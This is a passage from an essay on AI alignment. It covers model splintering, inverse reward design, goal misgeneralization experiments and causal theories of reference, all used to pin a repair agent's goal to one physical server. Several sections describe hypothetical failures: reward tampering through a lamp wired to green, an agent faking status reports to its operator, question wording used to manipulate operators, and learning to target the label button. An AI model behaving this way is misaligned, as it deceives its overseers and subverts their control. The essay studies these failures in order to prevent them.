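Whether the theorem covers machine A or program P depends on how we divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Let X₁ be the contents of A's memory and X₂ the contents of B's. They share P and its inputs. Anyone could recover these from either machine, and once they are known, the rest of A's memory gives little information about B's. So the shared program is roughly a natural latent across the two machines. The condition of A's fan is not one, because B's memory contains no trace of it. The forum post gives a similar example, in which two pistons of gas push against each other. They have the same pressure, which can be measured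 in either one, but each has its own temperature and density.

Now let X₁ be machine A on Monday and X₂ the same machine on Friday. They share A's lasting features, such as the pattern of bad sectors on its disk, which an engineer could find on either day. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* argues similarly that a teacup's shape is natural across different times, because it stays the same while the cup moves unpredictably. A's lasting features can therefore be a natural latent too, and the theorem can cover both the machine and the program.

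The guarantee for A holds only if the new model still makes the relevant predictions. A model that contains nothing about the machines except "P runs once" can't predict that the bad sectors found on Monday will still be there on Friday. It doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it contains A. Any model that predicts both days' observations and explains the link between them must contain the information about A's lasting features, even if it describes everything as computation. Designers could test for this by asking the agent what an engineer will find on A's disk, which is easier than searching its internal representations for a server.

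Even a model that passes the test may not be able to express U = a, because the goal is to keep A *intact*. Whether A is intact can change between Monday and Friday, so it isn't one of A's lasting features. We could instead divide A into its parts at a single moment. A spinning fan and a lit lamp each show that the power is on, but no single part shows that all the others work. A commenter on *Natural Latents* raised this problem using the example of a precisely engineered nanomachine, whose overall state nobody could read from any small piece. The reply was that this is "an active topic" for the researchers.

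Separating A from its neighbours is also a problem. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* acknowledges that its definition combines the shapes of all the rigid objects in a scene into a single variable. In a server room, the same definition would give one variable for the lasting features of A and B together. The post's numerical test doesn't address this, because it concerns kinds of objects. In the test, a program sorted about 150 irises into clusters twice. Each run's labels contained 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's labels left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. For individual objects, the post offers only a sketch of an argument.

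*Pointing to a Flower* deals with individual objects directly. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start of a detailed simulation of a garden, and a program then has to follow that flower as it moves, grows and replaces its molecules. It proposes choosing the boundary that lets the program predict distant things with the least information about what is inside. If the boundary drifted off the flower, the flower's cells would start inside it and end up outside. Predicting what was outside would then require a detailed record of their arrangement, which isn't needed if the boundary stays with the flower.

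The method can distinguish the flower from others that look the same, because each has its own fine structure. Machines A and B also differ in their wear and their bad sectors, even if their runs of P match exactly. Nobody had tried the method on a simulated flower when the post appeared, and the post suggests a moving wave as an easier first test. One commenter pointed out that a petal is an object too, so the program might follow a petal instead of the flower. The reply was that the user's first boundary goes around the whole flower. Someone would likewise have to start by drawing a boundary around machine A.

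## What if hardware, location, role and program come apart?

When the operators draw a boundary around machine A, it contains everything they might mean by "machine A": particular hardware, a rack slot, a network address and a run of P. These stayed together while the agent was learning its goal, so nobody had to say which of them mattered. But staff can separate them by moving servers, replacing parts or transferring work to other machines. A world model that allows for these changes has more detail than the goal U = a covers, whereas the merged model of A and B had less than the goal needs.

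Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death always accompanied it. A police AI that still used this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and would have to change the definition again if they learned to repair dead brains. Armstrong and Gorman call it "value splintering" when the concept that breaks down is somebody's goal. Extending the goal sensibly to the new model is "value extrapolation".

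### Refinement and refactoring

In Armstrong's formalism, a model M has three parts, F, E and Q. F is a set of features, such as pressure and temperature. E is the set of environments the model covers, each a combination of feature values. Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others.

A new model refines an old one if it covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. Formally, a map q from new environments to old ones must reach every old environment. The new model can also include environments that the old model never covered, and q is undefined on those.

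Armstrong's example is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount in the same way for every gas. The more accurate van der Waals equation also accounts for the space the molecules fill, which differs between gases. The map q drops this feature. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions are different environments in the new model, but q maps both to the same environment in the old model.

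A refactoring of a reward function R is a reward function R* for the new model that agrees with R wherever the old model applied. In symbols, R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that q maps to an old one.

Suppose the repair agent's old model had only the feature a, and its new model has four features in its place:

- h is 1 if A's original hardware is intact.
- l is 1 if a working server stands in A's slot in the rack.
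- r is 1 if a working server does A's job on the network, answering at A's address.
- p is 1 if the run of P that began on A is still going, on whatever machine.

The last of these differs from keeping P running somewhere, because machine B's own run doesn't count. During teaching, the four features were always either all 1 or all 0, and q maps these two cases to a = 1 and a = 0. Four binary features have sixteen combinations, so the old goal doesn't cover the other fourteen.

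Each of h, l, r and p is a refactoring of U = a. Any weighted mixture of them whose weights add up to 1 is also a refactoring, even a very odd one such as h + 0.5l + 0.5r − p. This mixture gives the right answer in every case from the teaching period, but an agent with this goal would lose a point for saving the run of P.

Armstrong therefore looks only at natural refactorings, which are simple to state in terms of the new features. A goal splinters when it has several natural refactorings that clearly disagree. He admits that "simple" and "clearly" are loose, and expects splintering to be a matter of degree. More detail doesn't always cause splintering. For example, if the agent learns to distinguish two shades of green in A's status light, all the natural refactorings may still agree.

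The order in which the agent learns things can hide the problem. Suppose its model at first identifies servers only by their hardware serial numbers. When it sees some servers move between racks, the natural way to extend its goal is to follow the serial number. If it learns about network addresses and runs of programs later, its goal is already about hardware, so it finds nothing ambiguous, even though the operators never chose hardware. Armstrong concludes that an agent should compare each new model directly with the one from its training, not with its latest version of the goal.

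### Average or worst case?

Three events in the data centre show how much the four readings can disagree. The average in the table gives them equal weight.

| Event | h | l | r | p | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff move A's run of P and its network address to B, then scrap A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Staff move A to another building and wipe it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
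| Staff replace all of A's parts, one by one, without moving it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Leaving A exactly as it is scores 1 on every reading, so an agent that averages the scores and an agent that uses the minimum score will both do that if they can. If they have to pick one of the three events, the averaging agent chooses to have the parts replaced, and the agent that uses the minimum is indifferent among the three.

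Suppose that A is wearing out and has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year. If it fails, all four readings drop to 0. The averaging agent scores replacing the parts at 0.75 and leaving A alone at 0.1, so it lets the staff replace them. The agent that uses the minimum scores replacement at 0 and leaving A alone at 0.1, so it keeps everyone away from A even though A will probably fail, a result few operators would want.

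The minimum is also 0 for both replacing A's parts and moving P to B, even though replacing the parts is at least as good on every reading and better on location. The agent can see that replacing the parts is safer without knowing what the operators meant.

Averaging also has problems. If the operators wanted A's original disks as evidence in a lawsuit, the event the averaging agent ranks highest would destroy them. The average also depends on how the agent counts readings. If it splits p into P's code and P's data, and both move together, the three averages become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that averaging over possible goals is the same as being certain of the average goal. The agent behaves as if its operators had asked for all four readings, weighted equally, so its doubt about what they meant never makes it more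 careful.

They prefer to plan for the worst case, but find that the result depends on two technical choices. The first is whether to take the minimum over a whole plan or separately at each step. In their tests, taking it at each step was much more reliable. The second is whether to take the minimum before or after averaging over chance outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether staff wipe A or replace its parts. Each reading then has an expected score of 0.5, so an agent that takes the minimum of the expected scores gets 0.5 and prefers the coin toss to either event. If it takes the minimum in each outcome first, it gets 0 and has no reason to toss a coin.

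The other choice is where to put zero on each reading's scale. Adding a constant to every score on one reading never changes which plan has the best average, but it can change which has the best minimum. If the agent scores everything relative to the replacement of A's parts, that event scores 0 on all four readings and the other two each have a minimum of −1. If it scores everything relative to the wiping of A, wiping A has the best minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they compared plans with what the agent would typically have experienced in training. For the repair agent, that would be a data centre where nobody had moved anything.

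Armstrong suggests a way of combining scores that falls between the average and the minimum, with diminishing returns for each reading. One version adds up the logarithms of the scores. This works well for goals measured in amounts, because it favours plans that score reasonably well on every reading. If the scores are only 0 or 1, it is as strict as the minimum, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method" and concedes that it doesn't really work for directly opposed goals.

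Armstrong has also proposed a way to measure how badly a goal has splintered. The agent finds the best score it could get on each reading by pursuing that reading alone, averages these scores, and subtracts the best average that any single plan can achieve. (Armstrong weights the readings by how simple they are and how well they fit the training data; this example weights them equally.) If the agent has to choose among the three events, it can get 1 on any one reading, but no event averages more than 0.75, so the result is 0.25. If it can also leave A alone, the result is 0. The readings still disagree about the three events, but the agent doesn't need to consult anyone because leaving A alone satisfies them all.

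### Merging runs the other way

The formalism doesn't cover an agent that merges the four states of machines A and B into two, "P is running" and "P is not running". The map q sends each new state to at most one old state, so it can reach only two of the original four. The new model therefore isn't a refinement, and the definition of a refactoring doesn't apply. Armstrong describes grouping states as the reverse of gaining knowledge about them.

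A later version of the formalism allows looser relations between models, so "P is running" can correspond to several old states at once. But this doesn't give "P is running" a value, because U = a doesn't meet the condition for carrying over exactly when states are merged. Armstrong himself is unsure whether the formalism is useful except as a thinking tool.

It does cover an agent that keeps its original model for judging plans. If the agent adds "P is running" as a feature and drops nothing, the result is a refinement. Armstrong's example is adding emotional states to a brain model without dropping the neurons.

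Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, thought Armstrong was combining two different problems. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and then meets a white cat. It will probably get the answer wrong, but its model hasn't changed. In many machine learning systems, the set of features never changes. Holtman would use the word "splintering" only for cases where a system revises its own model. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one problem may work for the other. Holtman agreed, but thought the two problems had to be prevented differently. The repair agent's operators could prepare for the first by including some server moves in its training, and for the second by stopping it from dropping features.

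Holtman also proposed avoiding the problem by defining rewards only in terms of the agent's physical sensor readings and the commands it sends, which every later model will keep. Such a goal wouldn't splinter, but a photograph of A's status light would satisfy it, which is the weakness de Blanc found in sensor-based goals. It also leaves unclear which of the four interpretations of A is meant, because the status light would look the same after staff had replaced every part behind it.

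Holtman ended by saying that measures of uncertainty are good at preventing many failures, but nobody should expect them to catch every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was more interested in how an agent could handle these situations by itself. Holtman's warning still holds, because an agent that has never thought of network addresses can't notice that its goal is ambiguous about them.

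### The instruction as evidence

The agent could also treat the instruction as evidence of what the operators want, rather than as a definition of its goal to be extended by some rule. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares this to recognising cats in videos. Nobody can write an exact rule for what a cat looks like, but a program can learn from labelled examples. A value learner would similarly learn from outcomes that people had labelled as good or bad.

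Labelled examples can mislead, however. Soares retells a story about a program that was trained to find tanks hidden in a forest but learned to detect brightness, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one. If the repair agent's examples show A only whole in its slot or completely broken, it could make the same kind of mistake and learn to protect the slot. Soares says a safe learner must notice when its examples don't cover something that might matter, and ask about it.

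Inverse reward design is a more formal version of this idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind and are likely to choose one that works well there. The probability that they choose a given reward is proportional to e^(βv), where v is how well an agent with that reward would do in those situations, judged by the designers' true goal, and β is how good the designers are at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true goal from the reward.

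Suppose obeying the instruction kept A intact in 90 per cent of training runs and B in 50 per cent. If β is 5 and the machines are otherwise alike, the operators were e^(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, times as likely to give this instruction if they cared about A as if they cared about B. The agent can therefore be fairly confident that they meant A. But h, l, r and p were equal to one another in every training run, so the instruction was equally likely under each of them, and the agent keeps its initial probabilities for which one the operators had in mind.

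"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a simulated landscape. A designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but forgets that there might be lava. The training map has no lava, but lava covers about 5 per cent of the test map. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the designer would have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava, so it plans for the worst case and mostly avoids the lava.

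A second test is closer to the problem of machine A. Two sets of sensors always agree in training, but in the test one set registers some lava as grass and the other registers it as a target. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sets register as one. The repair agent would similarly look for a plan that is acceptable under all four readings. The method did worse when the robot had to classify the terrain before evaluating it. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

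### Coins and cheese

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, studied how much a single answer can help, using a simple video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then put the coin in random places and stopped giving rewards.

Their algorithm, ACE, used 50 of the new levels to produce two possible goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person picked the right goal after seeing a picture of success under each, which provided a single bit of information.

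| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two goals | 65.42% |
| One human choice between the goals | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat random movement, and would ignore a coin behind it while jumping against the right-hand wall. Averaging improved the results, and one human choice improved them by about as much again. The figures don't show how many of the remaining failures came from a wrong goal and how many from clumsy play, because no agent was trained with rewards for coins in random places. The test was also favourable, because there were only two candidate goals and the person knew which was right.

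An agent that looks for alternative readings will usually find far too many. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes pictures that show one digit above another. In training, the two digits always match. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a program could just as well use the upper left curve of a zero, or hundreds of other details. It can learn which differences matter from unlabelled pictures, because they show which details vary separately. The repair agent could learn in the same way, without any rewards, that hardware and network addresses can change independently and that a server is rarely separated from its front panel.

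Operators could also include such cases in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level during training, the agent learned to find them anywhere in the level. But a few examples may not be enough. If staff move a server in only one training run in a thousand, an agent that fails in every such run loses at most a thousandth of its average score, and training may never correct the error.

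In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a result of this kind and offer a remedy. Regret is how far an agent's score in a situation falls short of the best possible score there. One part of their training system looks for situations where the agent's regret is high, and the agent practises on those. An agent that has learned the wrong goal does badly exactly where that goal differs from the true one, so it gets more and more practice there. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must do nearly as well as possible by the true goal, however common the situations where the goals differ become after training.

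One experiment used a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. With ordinary training it did, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the mazes. In a version with the cheese on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze at 1 per cent. The best one worked in every maze game tested, even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the two goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game.

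Such a system would soon find simulated server moves that the repair agent handles badly. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the situations where goals differ, and someone would have to decide what reward to give when P survives on B and A goes for scrap. Applying regret directly to the four readings doesn't avoid that decision. Each of the three events scores 0 on some reading where another event scores 1, so all three have a maximum regret of 1.

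### What should the agent ask?

The agent could ask its operators about the three events, starting with whether they would be satisfied if P moved to B and A was scrapped. If they say yes, they meant the role or the program, and the agent can stop asking because those two readings agree about all three events. If they say no, they meant the hardware or the location, and the agent can find out which by asking about replacing A's parts. Two questions are enough if the operators have exactly one of the four readings in mind.

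A real agent would have more than four readings to sort through. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether brains matter, its programmers have long since lost interest. People know that brains matter more than wind, but the system might not. Armstrong proposes asking about readings that fit the training data well and are hard to satisfy together. This would rule out most questions about the wind, and all questions about A as long as the agent can leave A alone.

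The agent could also use a model of the operators to predict what they would say, which Soares calls a "do what I mean" design. It may need to ask fewer questions, but it has to consider more than the operators' reactions. In his example, an operator asks a system to hide a friend who is in danger. The system could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. The operator might be happier with what she sees, but she wouldn't prefer this if she knew the truth. An agent that let A be scrapped and kept A's status page green would be doing the same thing.

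The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Shall I let them destroy the machine you told me to protect?" and "Shall I let them move the billing service to a newer machine?" could describe the same event. If the agent can predict the answer to each, it can choose its own goal by choosing the wording. Armstrong suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but accepts that a sufficiently capable agent could eventually get any answer with questions that all counted as honest. The repair agent is far less capable than that, and its operators can protect themselves quite well by asking to see the whole row of the table, with all four scores, before they answer.

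### When the operators haven't decided

The operators may sometimes have no answer. When they said "keep machine A intact", they may never have thought about staff replacing all its parts. Armstrong distinguishes people who haven't described their preference in enough detail from people whose preference is itself undefined. Asking more questions helps with the first group, but people in the second form a preference as they answer, and might have answered differently on another day.

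This is a problem for inverse reward design, which assumes a true reward exists to be discovered. If the operators haven't settled on a reading, there is no correct one yet, so the 1/4 assigned to each isn't its probability of being correct. The agent can still calculate the averages of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, but they would be a compromise between the readings, and the operators would have to decide whether they want one.

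People have often extended concepts beyond their first definitions without disaster. Armstrong's favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the writers had intended. But a concept can have more than one successor, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat and cold. According to Franklin and colleagues, only concepts that people can state mathematically never split in this way. P's source code might qualify, but "the run of P that began on A" doesn't, because somebody still has to say what counts as the same run after a restart.

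Asking why the operators wanted A can settle an undecided case. If they wanted invoices to go out, they can choose the role, and if they wanted evidence for a court, they can choose the hardware. Soares considers a more ambitious method, in which the agent works out what the operators would want if they knew more and had longer to think. He warns that a very capable system searching for arguments that would settle the operators' views might find ones that are persuasive but wrong. Asking the operators whether an argument is valid wouldn't help much, because it would already have persuaded them.

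Armstrong also mentions avoiding troublesome cases. If staff have to replace A's parts before anyone has decided what "intact" means, the agent can ask them to label and keep the old parts. The operators could then have the original hardware reassembled if that turned out to be what they wanted.

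## Can a name tie the goal to one physical object?

If staff put A's old parts in a cupboard and label them "machine A", the label still names them, although they no longer fit any description of a working server. Names seem to stay with objects even after descriptions stop fitting them. A goal that used "machine A" as a name might survive a new world model, because it would still be about whatever the operators pointed at, even if the agent had been wrong about what that was.

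### Names and descriptions

According to the description theory, a name refers to whatever best fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. For machine A, these might be "the server in slot 14", "the server with serial number 4471" and "the billing server".

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) argues that the description theory of names gives the wrong result when speakers are mistaken about the person they name. Many people believe only one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms for the natural numbers, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If the theory were right, these people would be talking about Dedekind when they say "Peano". Kripke thinks they are talking about Peano and have a false belief about him.

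In Kripke's alternative picture, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from person to person. *The Links of Causal Chains* (Kamp, 2022) calls the naming a kind of baptism. A speaker at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if she can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. She doesn't need to remember the chain correctly either. Suppose a speaker heard "Cicero" from Smith, who meant the Roman orator, but thinks she heard it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke holds that she still refers to the orator.

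The causal theory also explains how "machine A" can name a different server in each of two data centres. Each use of the name refers to the server at the start of its own causal chain. Devitt argues in *Semantics and the Ambiguity of Proper Names* that the theory gives the most plausible account of names with several bearers.

Suppose a clerk has confused the two servers in the inventory, so that the slot 14, number 4471 and billing work listed for A all belong to B. An agent whose goal consisted of those descriptions would protect B, while an agent that used "machine A" as a name would protect A and correct the inventory.

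Hilary Putnam applied the same idea to substances. He imagined a Twin Earth whose oceans contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. "Water" refers to H₂O when people on Earth use it and to XYZ when their twins do, even if neither group knows any chemistry. So people can name something first and find out later what it is made of. The diamond maximiser could not do this, because its designers had defined diamond in terms of basic carbon atoms, which turned out not to exist.

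In *Creating Friendly AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for AI, called "external reference semantics". Such an agent doesn't treat its current goals as correct by definition, so it can discover mistakes in them.

Kripke didn't claim to have a complete theory of how names refer. A causal chain leads from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to him. Kripke concluded that not every causal chain is enough to fix what a name refers to, but he didn't specify what else is needed. The designers of a repair agent have to specify those further conditions, because the agent has to act on them.

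### What did the operator name?

An operator points at a rack and says, "That's machine A." She is pointing at a metal case, a slot and a run of the program P. Philosophers call the difficulty of saying which of these she named the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because she could have named the thing in front of her as hardware, as a place or as a program.

Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, credits the qua problem to a 1983 paper by Kim Sterelny, which raises it at three points. The first is whether a speaker is naming an individual or a property. The second is which individual, since someone who names a kitten "Felix" is also in contact with the kitten minus its hair and with the kitten as it is at that moment. The third is which property, since the same animal is a mammal, soft and orange.

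All three matter in a server room. If "machine A" named a property, such as being a server of that model or running P, machine B would have that property too, and the goal would never have been about one object. If it named an individual, the operator could still have intended any of the four readings.

Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that the problem is an illusion, at least for words that name kinds. When hot acid shatters a glass beaker, the heat breaks it, not the acidity. Similarly, if Adam meets a strange animal and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he says this because the animal is an elephant, not because it is loud.

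Papic replies that an effect nearly always depends on many properties. The beaker might have survived if the glass had been thicker, so the thickness mattered as well as the heat. This isn't a problem in physics, but a name needs a single referent. The reply also applies to servers. Without the hardware, the operator would have had nothing to name. If the server had been in another slot, she would have pointed somewhere else, and if it hadn't been running P, she might not have named it. Causation gives no reason to choose the hardware, the slot or P as the referent over the other two.

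Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded that a speaker must also have in mind what sort of thing she is naming. This description can fit more than one object, because causal contact determines which of them she is naming. If the operator points at a machine and says "this physical server is machine A", the words "physical server" rule out the slot and the program, and she rules out B by pointing at A.

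Papic notes two drawbacks of this hybrid theory. It no longer tries to explain reference by causation alone, and it brings back the problem that speakers' descriptions can be mistaken. Jutronić, in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, still hopes for a causal explanation and expects the final answer to come from the study of how brains represent things. The operators can accept the first drawback because they want to protect a server, not explain reference. The second could affect them. If "machine A" turned out to be a virtual machine spread over three physical servers, the name would not refer to any single one of them, and the agent should report this to the operators instead of picking one.

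### Two spheres exactly alike

Without pointing, the operators may be unable to single out one object, however long their description. A 1952 dialogue by the philosopher Max Black shows why. One speaker imagines a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, exactly alike and each a mile in diameter. Anything true of one sphere is true of the other, including its distance from a sphere just like itself. When the other speaker tries to call one of them "a", the first asks which one he means. A visitor could name the sphere on his left, but the universe would then no longer contain only the two spheres.

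A long description could list details that distinguish server A from other servers, such as wear and bad sectors. But A will keep wearing and staff may replace the worn parts, so another server might come to fit the description better. An agent's world model may also leave out such differences, as with the interchangeable machines unit 1 and unit 2.

If a data centre has two halls that mirror each other, with server A in one and server B in the other, a description of A in general terms will also fit B, even if it covers the whole building. The operator could pick out A and name it by touching it, as long as she had no mirror image doing the same in the other hall. The touch is a past event, so nothing that happens later can make it a touch on B. The agent could also pick out A as the server on its left, but only until it turned round, which is the usual weakness of indexical goals. It can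 therefore use "on my left" to learn which server the name refers to, but it shouldn't keep those words as its goal.

### If the data centre is made of bits

If a name refers to the same object whatever that object is made of, it should still refer to it after we discover that the object is made of computation. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues that tables would still exist if a level of bits lay beneath quarks and electrons. After physicists discovered quantum mechanics, people had to stop believing that chairs consist of classical particles, but they had no reason to stop believing in chairs. If bits lie beneath electrons, then electrons are like molecules, which exist although they consist of something more basic.

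Chalmers then argues that the same holds for people who have spent their whole lives in a computer simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*:

1. Any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could turn out to be what underlies the real one.
2. If a computation could underlie the physical world, it doesn't matter how it runs, or whether somebody designed it as a simulation.
3. The computation must also have the right causal connection to people's experiences of the objects. In a lifelong simulation it does.
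4. So the objects around these people are real, and they are made of bits.

Putnam had reached a similar conclusion from the causal theory, arguing that such people's thoughts are causally connected to processes in the computer. Chalmers finds that argument inconclusive because the theory doesn't specify which connections are enough for a word to refer to something. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things, had seen plenty of fires, but "phlogiston" referred to nothing. Chalmers relies instead on what we would say about tables if we learned that physics was computational, and he defends the conclusion again in *The Simulation Hypothesis*.

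If the repair agent found out that the data centre is made of bits, A and B would still be two things, just as they would if it found out that the servers contain silicon. Chalmers requires a simulation of the physical world to have computational elements for every particle, so it would have some for A's particles and others for B's. Even a simulator that stored the contents of identical servers only once would need a separate position entry for each server to compute which one a leak would reach. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still differ, and U = a would have the same values as before.

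Merging A and B is a different kind of change, since it leaves only one entry and the agent learns nothing about what A is made of. The two changes are easy to confuse because "A is a computation" sounds like "A is P". But the computation underlying A would include its fan, dust and bad sectors, and P would be only one of the programs it could run. Two such computations could both run P, just as two metal boxes can.

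Chalmers accepts that there may be no exact set of bits that is a particular chair, just as no exact part of the quantum wavefunction is one. If so, a utility function couldn't identify A by listing its bits. The agent would still need a model that includes larger objects, such as servers.

### A copy with the same history

Chalmers imagines looking at his colleague Terry while his own duplicate, elsewhere in the world, looks at a duplicate of Terry. Both think "that's Terry", and both are right, because each is thinking about the man in front of him.

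Suppose someone builds a detailed simulation of the data centre, including the repair agent. The simulated server has the same delivery date and fault record as A, and a simulated operator once pointed at it and said, "That's machine A." Any description of A's history, however long, fits both servers. An agent whose goal was to preserve "the server with this history" might save the simulated one, which is probably cheaper to maintain. The name "A" still distinguishes them, because the real agent's use of it traces back to the physical server and the simulated agent's use to the simulated one.

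*Appearance and Reality* rejects Chalmers's view of simulated objects. It describes a simulated coconut as a set of symbols that people can interpret as a coconut, and argues that simulated goggles and a simulated user only add more simulation. By that standard, the simulated server isn't a server. The real agent doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the simulated server isn't machine A on either view. Chalmers also says that an isolated simulation with nobody connected to it is simply a simulation.

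Moving an agent from one world to another can make its beliefs about named objects false. Chalmers considers a man whom scientists connected to a simulation yesterday, and who now believes he is in a Las Vegas casino. His belief is false because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the world where he has spent most of his life. Likewise, if somebody moved the repair agent into a simulator overnight, "machine A" would still mean the physical server, and the simulator's positive status messages would be no evidence about that server.

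A move in the other direction is more likely, since developers often train agents in simulators before installing them. If the repair agent learned the name "machine A" in a simulator, the name's chain leads to a simulated server, which the developers may since have deleted. The operators should therefore give the real server a new name when they install the agent, and tell the agent to discard the old one. They shouldn't wait for the old name to shift to the real server by itself, because Chalmers's phrase "most of my life" doesn't specify how long that would take.

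### What the agent has to store

Kripke's speakers can refer to Feynman without knowing how his name reached them. The repair agent can't be so relaxed, because it has to decide which box gets the spare part. To use "machine A" as a causal pointer, it needs:

- **Records** of the naming and of what happened afterwards, such as a video of the operator with her hand on a metal case, and a log entry from June about a move from rack 4 to rack 7.
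- **A model of how its data came about.** Without one, the video is just an array of pixels. With one, the agent can infer that a particular box reflected the light that reached the camera.
- **A rule for following the chain** from the naming to the present. The rule has to specify the sort of thing to follow, here a physical server, and when to stop and ask.

One could object that this is still a description, namely "the physical server that caused this video". Kripke reports Robert Nozick's remark that any full theory of reference would trivially supply such a description, and answers that it would be completely different in kind from those the description theorists had in mind. The difference matters for the servers because this description mentions one particular recording, which B didn't cause.

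The agent should treat its records as evidence about which server is A, not as the definition of A. Suppose the log is unclear about whether staff swapped the servers in June, and the agent is 80 per cent sure that unit 1 is A. As before, its one spare part works with probability 0.9 in unit 1 and 0.95 in unit 2, and the other machine will fail. Repairing unit 1 saves A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and repairing unit 2 saves it with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. If the agent can find out for certain which unit is A before choosing, the probability of saving A rises to 0.72 + 0.19 = 0.91, so it has a good reason to investigate. An agent that only wanted P to run somewhere would put the part in unit 2 without investigating.

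The agent also gains nothing by altering the log to make unit 2 count as A. It judges that plan by where the chain really leads, so the plan still scores 0.19. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a similar safeguard for agents that learn what to value. An agent that judges plans with its current utility function has no incentive to manipulate that function's later output, but an agent that tries to predict and maximise its future reward does.

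### Which link in the chain?

Agents usually learn their goals from sensor data, which are effects of the objects the goals are about. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI some strawberries through a webcam and wants it to learn about the cause of the image rather than the image.

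Arbital's *Environmental goals* turns this into a test, using an apricot on a plate. The variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when the apricot is there. During training, the agent's actions are too limited to affect the later variables, which stay at zero. The reward during this period equals E₁. After training, the agent can change the later variables, and some of these changes bring reward more easily than apricots do. Ordinary training would probably teach it to take the easier reward. An agent passes the test if it uses its new abilities to get more apricots onto plates.

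The page suggests that designers could either try to make the agent identify E₁ as a cause of its data or train it not to tamper with the reward. Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is closer to something engineers could try with current tools, but he has more hope for the first if somebody else tampers with the reward. For example, a technician might wire server A's status lamp permanently to green. An agent that had learned only to leave the lamp alone might accept the green light, while one whose goal was about the server would check the server itself.

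Identifying the right cause of a label is hard because each label has many. When an operator labels A as intact, the server's condition affects the lamp, the lamp affects what she sees, and what she sees affects which button she presses. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* argues that the later causes will always predict the labels better. In its example, a user slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Explaining that label takes a theory of whatever presses the button rather than a theory of strawberries. The more an agent understands about people and buttons, the stronger the evidence seems that the goal is about the button.

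Experiments make this worse. If the agent presses the button itself while A is on fire, the label is still "intact", which appears to confirm that the button was the goal. Arbital suggests that the agent ask about the alternatives in words instead. Designers could also forbid any explanation of the labels that goes through the user's mind or the button. But a capable learner might then build a model of the user into an extremely complicated concept of a strawberry.

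So the qua problem comes up both at the start of the chain and along it. Causal contact doesn't solve it in either place, because the agent is also in contact with the lamp and the button. Specifying "a physical server" helps in both places, because a button isn't a server. The agent still has to learn what a server is, but it can learn that from thousands of other servers, without the operators' labels for machine A. It then needs the video only to find out which server the operators meant.

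### The pointers problem

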